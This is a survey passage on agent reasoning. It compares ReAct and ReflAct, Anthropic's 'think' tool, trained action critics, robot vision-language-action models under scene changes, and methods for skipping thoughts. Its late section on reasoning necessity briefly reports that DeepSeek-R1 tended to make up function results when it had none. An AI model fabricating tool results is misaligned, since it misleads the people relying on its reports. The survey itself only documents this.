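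A single plan did as well as ReAct in ALFWorld with every model tested with it. This agrees with experiments by Bhambri and colleagues, in which moving ReAct's guidance to the start of the prompt helped most models. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B in ScienceWorld, where the plan barely helped. The researchers think weaker models have trouble following a plan they wrote many steps earlier.

ReflAct never did worse than ReAct in the table, but its lead was uneven, which the average doesn't show. The reported improvement of 36.4% in ALFWorld is the mean of four relative gains, and most of it comes from Llama-3.1-8B, whose success rate more than doubled. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gain is three games out of 134. In Jericho, each game accounts for five percentage points.

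In the household comparison, the two methods also differed in how often the agent reasoned. In the solved example for ReAct, the player writes three thoughts for six commands, while the ReflAct version has a reflection before every command. In the ScienceWorld examples, both players reason before every command, and ReflAct's lead was smaller there for every model except Llama-3.1-70B. But frequency cannot explain the whole lead. When Llama-3.1-8B had to list its goal, location, inventory and a thought about the next action at every step, it solved 39.6% of the household games, compared with 60.5% with ReflAct. Relating the situation to the goal seems to have helped more than just listing both.

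The researchers also added Reflexion to each agent for three rounds. Even then, the ReAct agents and the agents without thoughts did worse than ReflAct did on its first attempt. GPT-4o with ReflAct completed only two more household games after Reflexion was added, apparently because ReflAct had already prevented most of the mistakes that Reflexion's lessons could have corrected.

### A tool that only records a thought

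Agents for business use now mostly act by calling tools, which are functions such as a database search or a refund. In March 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a "think" tool that gives the model a place to reason between calls. Its only input is a piece of text called a thought. The software developer Simon Willison, in *The "think" tool*, noted that the tool does nothing; the thought just becomes part of the record. In effect, it is the "think:" line from Yao's household code, written as a tool call.

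The model decides when to call the tool, though the tool's description and the prompt can influence that decision. Anthropic tested the tool with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which the agent has to follow a company's rules while it looks up and changes records. The score is the average probability that the agent completes a task in one attempt.

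| Setup | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 0.370 | 0.783 |
| "Think" tool | Between the other two | 0.812 |
| "Think" tool and a prompt with examples of how to reason | 0.570 | |

In the airline tasks, which have more complicated rules, the tool alone helped somewhat, about as much as letting the model think before it responded. The gain was large only with the longer prompt. Anthropic did not test that prompt without the tool, so some of the gain may come from the prompt's guidance rather than the extra thinking. On SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, the tool raised the score by 1.6% on average.

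The gains on τ-bench also held when Anthropic required the agent to succeed at the same task up to five times in a row, which suggests that the agent became more consistent. Anthropic found no benefit when a task needed only one tool call or several independent ones, or when the instructions were simple. In those cases, the next action doesn't depend on an earlier result.

Anthropic has since added a note to its description that recommends using the model's built-in thinking instead in most cases. Docker's *Think Tool*, the documentation for a similar tool, also describes the tool as unnecessary for models that can already reason internally and recommends it for smaller or older ones.

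### How current Claude models think between tool calls

With the built-in thinking of early 2025, the model thought before it began its response, so it could not reason about tool results that arrived later. Thinking between tool calls, which Anthropic calls interleaved thinking, removed this limit. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* explains that for the earlier Claude 4 models, developers had to request it through an experimental option dated May 2025.

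According to Anthropic's manual *Thinking*, reasoning about results after an action is now automatic in all Claude models that decide when to think. On some of them, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, developers cannot turn thinking off. The model can use a tool's result to decide what to do next, or chain several calls with reasoning in between. The manual describes these uses but does not measure how much they help.

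Although developers cannot switch thinking off, the model decides after each result whether thinking is worthwhile. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes an effort setting that makes thinking more or less likely. Most of the reasoning usually comes right after a new message from the user. When the model only has to process a tool result, it may skip thinking even at the highest setting, and it tends to think less as a conversation gets longer. ReflAct, by contrast, asks for a reflection before every action. A developer can ask for the same in the prompt, but no setting guarantees it.

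When a program returns a tool's result, it must also send back the model's earlier thinking unchanged, so that the model can continue from where it stopped. Developers can read at most a summary of this thinking, written by another model. They therefore cannot correct an agent by editing its thoughts, a method Yao and colleagues used with ReAct.

Some of these models also write short progress updates for the person watching. In Anthropic's example, an agent looking for the cause of a failing login test reports that the program never renews an expired access token, and says it is about to edit the file responsible. Such an update can look like a ReAct thought, but it is separate from the model's reasoning and can appear whether or not the model has reasoned at that point.

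### Training a model to judge actions

Prompts and tools let a model reason about results, but how well it reasons depends on its training. *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026) describes reinforcement learning over whole multi-step tasks as a central way to train agents. The model attempts a task, and training makes the text it wrote more likely if the attempt earned a high reward. A model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from, so developers often train it on solved examples first.

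A reward for the whole task also doesn't show which action was wrong. *Agentic Critical Training* (Liu and colleagues) addresses this by rewarding individual judgements. At each step of an expert's trajectory, the untrained model proposed an action. If it differed from the expert's, the model was shown both in random order and asked to reason about which was better. The model received a reward of 1 for choosing the expert's action. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, it received 0.1 for choosing the other action if that was a valid command. It lost 0.5 for a reply in the wrong format.

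The 8-billion-parameter model answered every question eight times, and training compared the answers with one another. An answer with reward $r$ gets the weight

$$\hat{A} = \frac{r - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward of the eight answers and $\sigma_r$ their standard deviation. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Suppose five answers choose the expert's action and three choose the other, which is a valid command. The mean is then 0.66 and the standard deviation 0.44, so each right answer gets a weight of about 0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29. Training makes the whole text of the right answers more likely, including whatever reasoning led to them. If all eight agree, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

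Before this training, Qwen3-8B chose the expert's action in 45% of new household decisions, slightly worse than a coin toss. Training nearly doubled this share. The model itself had proposed the alternatives, so it is not surprising that it often preferred them before training. The method assumes that the expert's action is better, which may not be true when an agent is searching and two cabinets are equally promising.

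After the judging stage, the model learned to imitate the expert's actions and, in the full version, went through reinforcement learning on whole tasks. The finished agent proposes its own actions instead of comparing pairs. The table shows success rates in percent, except for ScienceWorld, where it shows the average score out of 100.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
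|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, but told to reason | 50.0 | 39.3 | 15.5 | 18.7 |
| Imitation | 85.7 | 79.9 | 28.0 | 21.9 |
| Judging, imitation | 89.8 | 83.6 | 32.0 | 32.9 |
| Imitation, whole tasks | 94.3 | 90.8 | 39.5 | 30.5 |
| Judging without written reasoning, imitation, whole tasks | 94.5 | 92.5 | 38.5 | 28.1 |
| Judging with written reasoning, imitation, whole tasks | 96.2 | 91.5 | 42.8 | 34.6 |

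The judging stage improved every score, though by only one game in the new ALFWorld rooms when the model also trained on whole tasks. More training alone does not explain the gains, because a second round of reinforcement learning on whole tasks lowered all four scores.

The last two rows best separate the effect of reasoning from that of the data. Both models were trained on the same pairs with the same rewards, but one had to choose without writing anything first. On WebShop and ScienceWorld, only the model that reasoned about the pairs did better than one that had skipped the judging stage. In ALFWorld, reasoning made little difference. Liu and colleagues evaluated each trained model three times, which doesn't show how much the scores would change if they repeated the training.

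Rewarding the choice also worked better than having the model copy explanations. In the copying method, a model learns to reproduce a written explanation of why the expert's action led to a better result. After the judging and imitation stages, Qwen3-8B beat a model trained this way in all four columns of results, with the largest difference in ScienceWorld (32.9 against 22.8). Imitating short expert actions may also weaken general reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen3-8B fell from 51.5% to 44.6% after imitation training on household games, but scored 53.4% after the judging stage alone.

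Two printed runs show what the full training can do. A model trained only by imitation cleaned a cloth at the sink, tried to put it in a cabinet from there, and repeated the failed command more than 30 times. The fully trained model made the same kind of mistake with a spoon. After three commands had no effect, it wrote that it was still at the sink and had to go to the dining table first, and then went there. Liu and colleagues see this recovery as a benefit of learning to judge actions. But the pairs came from successful expert runs, which would rarely contain such a failure, and the model had also practised whole games, where its own commands could fail. That practice may have contributed as much to the recovery as the judging stage did.

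## Robots and computer-use agents that act directly

Many robots still go from a camera image to a movement without writing anything in between. The usual design is now the vision-language-action model (VLA). Developers take a model that already handles images and text and train it further on recorded robot demonstrations, mostly by behaviour cloning. The model's broad knowledge of objects and words might help it cope with change better than older policies. In tests since 2025, VLAs have scored very high on familiar tasks and much lower after changes to the scene. Many of these drops have different causes from the knife agent's failure.

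### How a VLA turns an image into a movement

For each decision, a VLA receives camera images and an instruction, such as to put the tomato sauce in the basket. Many also receive the position of the robot's own joints. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, write the calculation as

$$a_t = f_a(f_r(f_v(o_t), \ell)).$$

The vision encoder $f_v$ turns the images $o_t$ into vectors, and the action head $f_a$ turns the model's internal result into a movement $a_t$. For a typical robot arm, $a_t$ is seven numbers: three to move the gripper, three to rotate it and one to open or close it. The instruction is $\ell$. The reasoning stage $f_r$ is optional, and a VLA that acts directly leaves it out.

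Some action heads produce the numbers one after another, as a language model produces words. Others predict a chunk of several movements at once, either in a single calculation or by refining random numbers into movements. In *LIBERO-MOR*, a robustness test by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), a chunk covers ten steps, so an attempt of 220 steps needs 22 decisions. While the robot carries out a chunk, it is briefly open loop, meaning that it doesn't use new observations to correct its movements.

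Speed is the main reason to skip written reasoning. A moving arm needs its next command on time, and a written thought can take far more tokens than the movement. Chen and colleagues found that late commands did more harm than missing ones in all seven VLAs they tested. With delayed commands, the models kept on average 48% of their usual success rate, compared with 70% when some commands were dropped. A late command was probably computed for a position the arm had already left. A robot can avoid this by standing still while it thinks, but the task then takes longer.

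### Scores before and after a change

Most of these tests build on LIBERO, a benchmark with a simulated robot arm and 40 tasks in four groups: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except that the objects start in very slightly different positions. A model can therefore score well by memorising the demonstrations.

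*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained on LIBERO, changing one aspect of the tasks at a time. The table shows success rates in percent for five of the ten models.

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 1.1 | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
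| Robot's starting pose | 4.1 | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8 | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background textures | 25.3 | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Object layout | 31.6 | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

A new camera viewpoint or starting pose lowered performance the most. Some of the changes were larger than Fei and colleagues' word "modest" suggests, since the camera could be up to twice as far away as in training.

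Adding a second camera on the robot's wrist made OpenVLA-OFT much less sensitive to the main camera's viewpoint. Wrist cameras also help explain why several models coped with new lighting. When the researchers blacked out only the main camera, three models still succeeded in 43 to 67% of attempts, but they almost never succeeded when both cameras were blacked out.

Newer models lose less performance when conditions change. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a model called ABot-M0 scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus without further training. It did well with new lighting (94.9%) and backgrounds (94.1%), but worse with new camera viewpoints (65.7%) and starting poses (60.8%). *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 87.8% overall and 96.2% with new starting poses, but only 60.9% with new viewpoints.

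The most recent test, LIBERO-MOR (November 2026), is harsher. It applies 22 kinds of change at three strengths, including blurred images, hidden parts of the scene and errors in the robot's estimate of its own position. Seven VLAs that had scored 79% to 97% on the original tasks averaged 40% to 63% on this test. π0.5, a successor to π0, did best, falling from 97% to 62.7%. Hiding part of the image did the most damage, cutting the models' success rate to about a third of its usual level.

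Such averages depend on how severe the designers make the changes. With motion blur, π0.5 kept 67% of its usual success rate at the mildest setting, 36% at the middle one and 0.5% at the strongest. A low average can therefore come from a few settings where a model fails completely.

### Memorised movements

A robot has to find an object again after it has moved to do its task well. Fei and colleagues tested two kinds of layout change separately and found that several models handled extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target object had moved. They conclude that the models had learned where the object usually was.

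Zhou and colleagues moved the target object in steps. OpenVLA and π0 always failed once it was more than 0.2 units from its usual position, while π0.5 sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4. In many of the failures, the arm reached for the old position. In one demonstration, the researchers instructed the robot to put a bottle of salad dressing in the basket. When they removed the bottle, the robot closed its gripper where the bottle normally stood, and when they put a can of alphabet soup there, it took the soup. The paper does not report how often this happened.

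Unlike the open-loop planners, these robots receive new images throughout the attempt, so they have the information that would reveal the mistake. But training did little to make them use it, because reaching for the usual place works on nearly every recording, much as repeating the last action did for the copycat driving policies. The bound on compounding errors helps little here, because if an object has been moved, the robot may start in a situation the expert never faced.

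Another demonstration is closer to the failure in the kitchen game. A model could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when one instruction asked for both. Zhou and colleagues see this as a lack of task understanding. A written list of subgoals might fix this kind of failure.

### What happens without the right instruction

In the LIBERO-Plus results, rewording the instruction hurt performance less than most other changes. One explanation is that the models barely needed the instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the success rates, in percent, of three VLAs on the original tasks with and without an instruction.

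| Model | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Given | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| | Removed | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 |
| π0 | Given | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 | 94.2 |
| | Removed | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 |
| π0.5 | Given | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| | Removed | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 |

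The Goal tasks share one scene, so the robot can identify the task only from the instruction, and every model did badly without it. In the other groups, the robot can often infer the task from how the objects are arranged. Fei and colleagues also found, in a similar test, that OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed instructions for the Object tasks. But they found a significant loss on the Long tasks, where Fang and colleagues measured a loss of only about ten points.

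A stricter test is to give the robot a different task in a familiar scene. Fang and colleagues wrote 50 such tasks, including some whose target had previously been part of the background, and recorded whether the robot did the new task or the one from its training.

| Model | Did the new task | Did the old task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

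On 15 of these tasks, the researchers removed the object that the robot had learned to handle in that scene. The models' average success rate rose from 20% to 40%, so they had failed partly because they tended to do the old task even when they were able to do the new one.

Language can still affect what such models do. In LIBERO-MOR, some instructions contained competing text that was irrelevant to the task. OpenVLA-OFT then almost never succeeded, even at the mildest setting, although it had completed 69% of the tasks with no instruction at all in the test by Fang and colleagues. AVA-VLA's performance also collapsed, while the other five models kept roughly 60 to 73% of their usual success. The text clearly affected OpenVLA-OFT's movements, but not in a way that followed its meaning. Chen and colleagues suggest examining how the model formats and attends to instructions, and which instructions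 its training covered.

Fang and colleagues also propose a repair that involves no written reasoning. The system predicts one movement with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and one without it, $a_{\text{uncond}}$, and then exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}}).$$

Suppose the object from training is on the left and the requested one is on the right. Without the instruction, the model would move the gripper 4 cm to the left, and with it only 1 cm. If $\omega$ is 2 and movements to the right are positive, the result is $-4 + 2(-1+4) = 2$, so the gripper moves 2 cm to the right. When a separately trained model made the prediction without an instruction, this method raised π0.5's success on the new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7%, but the robot still did the old task more often than the new one.

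Simple rewording is easier to deal with. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) expanded 40 training instructions into 800 by paraphrasing each one 20 times. Training without the paraphrases lowered the score for reworded instructions by 12.3 points and made no difference to the other six kinds of change. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), models' success rates with paraphrased instructions still ranged from 51% to 82%, and the model that handled changes best overall came fourth on paraphrases.

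### Failures that written reasoning may not reach

A robot that correctly reasons that it should pick up a cup can still reach the wrong distance if it misjudges where the cup is. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a system whose high-level planner interprets the instruction, so rewordings never reach the part that controls the arm. Yet a new camera viewpoint cut the system's success rate by 78.8 percentage points, to 9.8%, and a new object layout cut it by 21.3 points, to 67.3%.

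More varied training can fix much of this. Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 successful attempts from altered scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with new camera viewpoints, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses. The same procedure generated the training and test scenes, so the gains may be smaller for other kinds of changes.

How a model expresses movements also matters. Many policies use coordinates fixed in the room, so the same grasp can require very different numbers when the arm starts somewhere else. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) has the model choose a local reference frame from what it observes and predict the movement within that frame. This method had the best results in the paper's comparison on six of the seven types of change in LIBERO-Plus, with the largest improvements for camera viewpoints (69.7%)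 and starting poses (66.0%).

Trinh and colleagues tested more directly whether reasoning protects a robot from bad images. They compared three models on LIBERO with and without strong random noise in the camera image.

| Model | Reasoning before a movement | Clean images | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | None | 96.5% | 89.0% |
| DeepThinkVLA | Written chain of thought | 93.0% | 92.7% |
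| RD-VLA | Twelve rounds of internal calculation, without text | 89.2% | 14.8% |

DeepThinkVLA's success rate barely fell on noisy images, but its written reasoning does not seem to explain this. With the reasoning switched off, its success rate on those images was only 1.5 points lower, which could be due to chance. The model had learned to write a chain of thought before acting, so skipping it should, if anything, have hurt its performance.

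This test is limited because there was hardly any loss for the reasoning to prevent. Switching the reasoning off after a more damaging change, such as a new camera viewpoint, would be more informative. The experiment also includes only one model of each type. RD-VLA's collapse shows that extra computation before a movement does not by itself make a robot robust, but other models that reason without text may do better.

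*Guide, Think, Act* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. Its model first identifies the parts of the scene that matter for the task and how the robot can handle them. It did better than other methods after changes to the images, the robot's state and the objects. This kind of reasoning is about locations, so it could plausibly help where a list of subgoals would not. However, the other methods used differently built models, so they may have done worse for other reasons.

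### Adding reasoning to a VLA

*Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski et al., 2024) presented an early design. Ordinary chain of thought only breaks a task into steps, but a robot also has to connect those steps to what it sees. Before predicting the action, the model therefore writes a plan, the current subtask, the next movement in words (such as moving the arm left), and the positions of the gripper and the visible objects.

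Robot recordings do not come with such text, so the researchers generated it, using other pretrained models to find the objects and describe the steps. They then trained the VLA to write the text followed by the recorded action. Training on this text raised OpenVLA's success rate by 28 percentage points on tasks that differed from its training, without any new robot demonstrations. However, writing the text makes the model slower, because an OpenVLA action takes seven tokens, one for each number, and the full chain adds several hundred.

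The benefit of reasoning depends on the task. The model in *ThinkingVLA* (2026) writes a plan, generates a picture of how the scene should look next, reasons in text about how to get there and then moves. On a real robot, every version of the model, with or without these stages, succeeded 90% of the time at hanging up a cup, which took a single step. On long tasks, the full model did 25 to 40 percentage points better than versions that used only text or only pictures.

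Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, described in a technical report (2025), can also think in words before it moves. When asked to sort clothes by colour, it might write that the gripper should move left, closer to the clothes. This is meant to split one hard translation, from a general instruction to joint movements, into two easier ones. In tests on real robots, the same model made considerably more progress on multi-step tasks with thinking switched on.

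The report also shows a recovery that the early planners would not have made. A humanoid robot was packing objects into a bag when a water bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left. The model's next thought was to pick up the bottle with the left hand, and the robot did so. No separate program had to report the failure, though this is a single chosen example.

Short thoughts were not enough for the hardest tasks. On eight long tasks, some of which required a web search or remembering where things had been, the thinking VLA alone achieved at most 44% of the possible progress. Google DeepMind then added a larger reasoning model to plan for it, a division of labour similar to SayCan's. The combination often came close to 80%. The results were worse when the planner was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and the developers counted the reasons why steps failed.

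| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | Specialised reasoning model as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Step ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Movement failed | 13% | 9% |
| All failures | 44.5% | 22% |

Better planning accounts for most of the difference. With better planning, failed movements were as common as wrong plans. The VLA itself is also weakest at new movements. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* product page gives progress scores of 0.83 for familiar situations, 0.81 for visual changes and 0.76 for new instructions, but 0.54 when the robot has to adapt its movements.

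Google has kept this division. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) describes a VLA that controls whole humanoid robots and a separate reasoning model that plans, talks to people and tracks progress. The reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can work out the next step while the VLA carries out the current one, which Google says avoids "stop-and-think" pauses. The reasoning model still often misjudges progress. When it had to identify which fifth of a task a video frame belonged to, it was right 57.4% of the time, though this was better than the other models tested. In November, Parada (2026) announced the newest version of the VLA in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. It is meant to improve dexterity, reliability and safety.

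### Computer-use agents and games

A computer-use agent receives a screenshot and a request, and responds by clicking, scrolling and typing. A click is a pair of screen coordinates, so a model can produce it as directly as a VLA produces a movement. But most screens don't change until the next click, so pausing to reason is less disruptive than it is for a moving robot arm.

Several developers have compared such agents with and without written thoughts. Aguvis, an agent from 2024, performed worse without them. OpenCUA (2025) found that training only on screenshots and actions brought little improvement, even with more data, and added detailed reasoning to the recordings.

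ByteDance's UI-TARS (2025) worked well without reasoning on screens similar to those it had seen in training, but reasoning was more useful on unfamiliar ones. On three benchmarks similar to its training data, it chose the next action slightly less accurately when it wrote a thought first and made a single prediction. Thoughts did help there when the model could make many predictions for each step and the best one counted. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks for which it had no matching training data, thoughts helped even with a single prediction.

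Google DeepMind's game-playing agents seem to show a larger benefit. SIMA (2024) played three-dimensional video games with a keyboard and mouse, using only the screen image and short instructions such as "climb the ladder". SIMA 2 (2025) can reason about a goal and explain what it intends to do, and it came much closer to human players' success rate. But SIMA 2, unlike SIMA, is built on a Gemini model. It also had additional training, so comparing the two agents cannot separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of the stronger base model and the training.

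### Better plans and worse aim

Thinking can also get in the way of simple movements. Peng, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents*, tested general vision-language models in a simulated home. These models are not VLAs. They choose basic commands, such as turning left by 30 degrees or moving forward by half a metre, after looking at an image of the room. The benchmark tests four skills separately:

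- In perception tasks, the model lists the visible objects, where they are and what they are standing on.
- In alignment tasks, it turns its view until a visible object is exactly in the centre.
- In navigation tasks, it has to get within one metre of an object that it can see from the start.
- In planning tasks, it carries out a household chore and can use ready-made commands for moving around.

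In February 2026, Peng and colleagues reported that when Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus had to think before every action, perception and planning improved, but success at alignment and navigation fell significantly. They suspect that long reasoning needlessly complicates simple actions, but they did not test this explanation. Both models date from 2025.

Other results from the same benchmark cast doubt on whether reasoning always harms aim. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, was the best of 15 models at both alignment (64%) and navigation (63%). GPT-4o, which does not reason this way, scored 8% and 50%. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning either, but it shows that a model can reason and still be comparatively good at fine control.

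The researchers also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet help with one skill at a time. When it had to find an object and centre its view on it, a ready-made plan made little difference, but a command that pointed the view straight at the object helped a great deal. In longer chores, both a ready-made plan and a command for jumping to a visible object helped.

Some failures on this benchmark resemble the loop in the kitchen. One agent turned left 30 degrees, then turned right 15 degrees twice, which returned it to its starting view. The same image can then lead to the same commands again, and Peng and colleagues observed that such repeated views sometimes trapped an agent in a loop.

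## When acting without thinking works as well

Written reasoning takes time and computation at every step, and it doesn't always improve results. In the Jericho text adventures, one model finished more games without thoughts than with ReAct, and some vision-language models aimed less accurately when they had to think first. Several groups have tried to find out which thoughts an agent can skip, first by comparing tasks and then by comparing individual steps.

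### The same tasks with and without thoughts

*Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, March 2025), an early study, compares ReAct with and without its thoughts on 55 tasks each from ALFWorld, WebShop and HotpotQA. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by ordinary language models (Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

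| Model | ALFWorld, thoughts | ALFWorld, none | WebShop, thoughts | WebShop, none | HotpotQA, thoughts | HotpotQA, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.6 | 76.4 | 70.9 | 78.2 | 27.3 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.6 | 83.6 | 70.9 | 87.3 | 30.9 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.6 | 80.0 | 78.2 | 70.9 | 43.6 | 40.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.1 | 94.6 | 76.4 | 89.1 | 30.9 | 43.6 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that acting directly suits structured tasks such as shopping, and that complex tasks still need reasoning. The results for the two ordinary models fit this conclusion. Without thoughts, they solved four and six fewer household games but completed four and nine more purchases. The results for the reasoning models don't fit, because DeepSeek-R1 did worse without thoughts on all three kinds of task and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on all three. The choice of model therefore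 mattered at least as much as the type of task. Most of the differences are small, and the agents solved 429 of 660 tasks with thoughts and 444 without.

The WebShop scores are surprisingly high, well above the best human workers' success rate. The selected tasks may have been easy or the scoring lenient, but either problem should affect both versions of the agent equally.

Some agents that recent comparisons count as acting "without thoughts" may still be reasoning. Zhou and colleagues attribute the reasoning models' steadier household results to their built-in reasoning, which suggests that these models could still think before answering when the extra ReAct thought was removed. Even switching off the built-in thinking may not stop a model from reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote visible reasoning in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions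 when its thinking was disabled. Stricter instructions to give only the answer reduced this in the models tested, but lowered their accuracy by about 15 percentage points on average.

Reasoning models had a much clearer advantage in writing plans. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a correct plan 94% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 91%, compared with 60% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 20% for GPT-4o. But in a test of calling functions with the right inputs, GPT-4o scored 89% and DeepSeek-R1 only 16%. Zhou and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 tended to make up results when it had no real ones. Not all reasoning models are weak at calling functions, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86% on the same test.

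### How much thinking a single tool call needs

The amount of reasoning can matter as much as whether there is any. In *Brief Is Better*, Qi (2026) had the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B choose one of two to four functions for a request and fill in the function's inputs. A program cut off the model's reasoning after a set number of tokens, then asked for the function call. The table shows percentages of 200 tasks, excluding a few replies that the program could not read.

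| Reasoning tokens allowed | Correct | Wrong function from the list | Function that does not exist | Right function, wrong inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0 | 30.5 | 3.0 | 19.5 |
| 32 | 64.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 32.0 |
| 64 | 58.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 38.5 |
| 128 | 51.5 | 10.5 | 8.5 | 29.0 |
| 256 | 25.0 | 28.0 | 18.0 | 27.5 |
| 512 | 22.5 | 32.5 | 20.0 | 23.5 |

About a sentence of reasoning was enough for the model to choose the right function. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, followed the same pattern. Its score rose from 40.5% without reasoning to 82.5% with 32 tokens of reasoning, then fell to 18% with 256.

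Qi attributes the collapse to reasoning that misleads the model. But with a 256-token limit, the Qwen models never stopped on their own, and in one weather task the small model called a function for photosynthesis. It may have finished reasoning and then run on into unrelated text. Phi-3-mini, which usually stopped before the limit, also did worse with long reasoning, but still better than with none. The collapse is therefore probably specific to small models that don't stop on their own.

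### Leaving out the thought at one turn

An agent may need to think at some turns and not at others. Ning, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Omit*, tested this on 200 WebShop tasks with Qwen3-8B. They deleted the agent's thought at one turn, let the agent continue to the end, and repeated this for each of the 12 possible turns.

Deleting a thought from the middle of an attempt saved tokens and improved accuracy, but deleting the first thought or one near the end did harm. Ning and colleagues suggest that the first thought contains the overall plan. Without a late thought, the agent lost track of what it was doing and wrote more text to recover.

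This is weak evidence about any particular turn, because the unmodified agent succeeded on only 6.93% of the tasks, or about 14 of 200. A difference of a few purchases could change whether thinking at that turn looked unnecessary. The researchers also removed only one thought at a time, so the agent still had its earlier thoughts and could think again afterwards.

The agent was then trained to leave out thoughts and old observations on its own, which it did mostly between turns 3 and 10. Its success rate rose to 23.57%, compared with 6.93% for an untrained model, and its token use fell from 16,741 to 8,764 per task. Most of the increase in success rate may come from training on the task rather than from the omissions.

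### Estimating how long a thought remains useful

A thought can support several later actions, so whether an agent can skip thinking at turn 5 may depend on what it wrote at turn 3. *When Should Agents Think?* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by deleting all reasoning after a certain turn and having the model generate each later action four times. Some thoughts were enough for the model to reproduce only its next action, while others were enough for several turns.

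Generating actions again and again is slow, so they looked for a cheaper measure. If the model no longer needs new reasoning, the action it originally took should remain about as probable without it. For an action $a$ with $M$ tokens and a context $h$, they calculate the average log-probability

$$\ell(a \mid h) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log \pi(a_m \mid h, a_{<m}),$$

where $a_{<m}$ stands for the tokens of the action before the $m$th. When this value fell only slightly, the model could usually still reproduce the action. Their training method, RACE, uses the measure to shorten successful trajectories:

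1. Calculate $\ell$ for every action with all the reasoning in place.
2. Delete the reasoning at turn 2 and recalculate $\ell$ for that turn's action and all later ones.
3. If none of these values falls by more than 0.001, leave the reasoning out. Otherwise, put it back.
4. Do the same at each following turn, without restoring anything deleted earlier.

The limit is strict enough that a token's probability could fall only from 0.900 to about 0.899. But small losses can add up over many turns because each comparison starts from the already shortened trajectory, which always keeps the first thought.

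The model first learns to imitate the shortened trajectories. It then practises whole tasks with reinforcement learning, which also trains it to end its reasoning immediately at turns where the procedure marked reasoning as unnecessary. The table compares this with ordinary training of the same model, Qwen3.5-9B. AppWorld consists of everyday tasks in simulated apps, and DeepSearch consists of questions that the agent answers with a search engine.

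| Benchmark | Success, ordinary training | Success, RACE | Reasoning tokens, ordinary | Reasoning tokens, RACE | Turns without reasoning, RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 74.6% | 73.3% | 2,073 | 1,403 | 70% |
| WebShop | 52.0% | 53.4% | 2,702 | 535 | 56% |
| AppWorld | 65.3% | 65.1% | 3,545 | 1,900 | 52% |
| DeepSearch | 35.8% | 35.0% | 2,163 | 822 | 6% |

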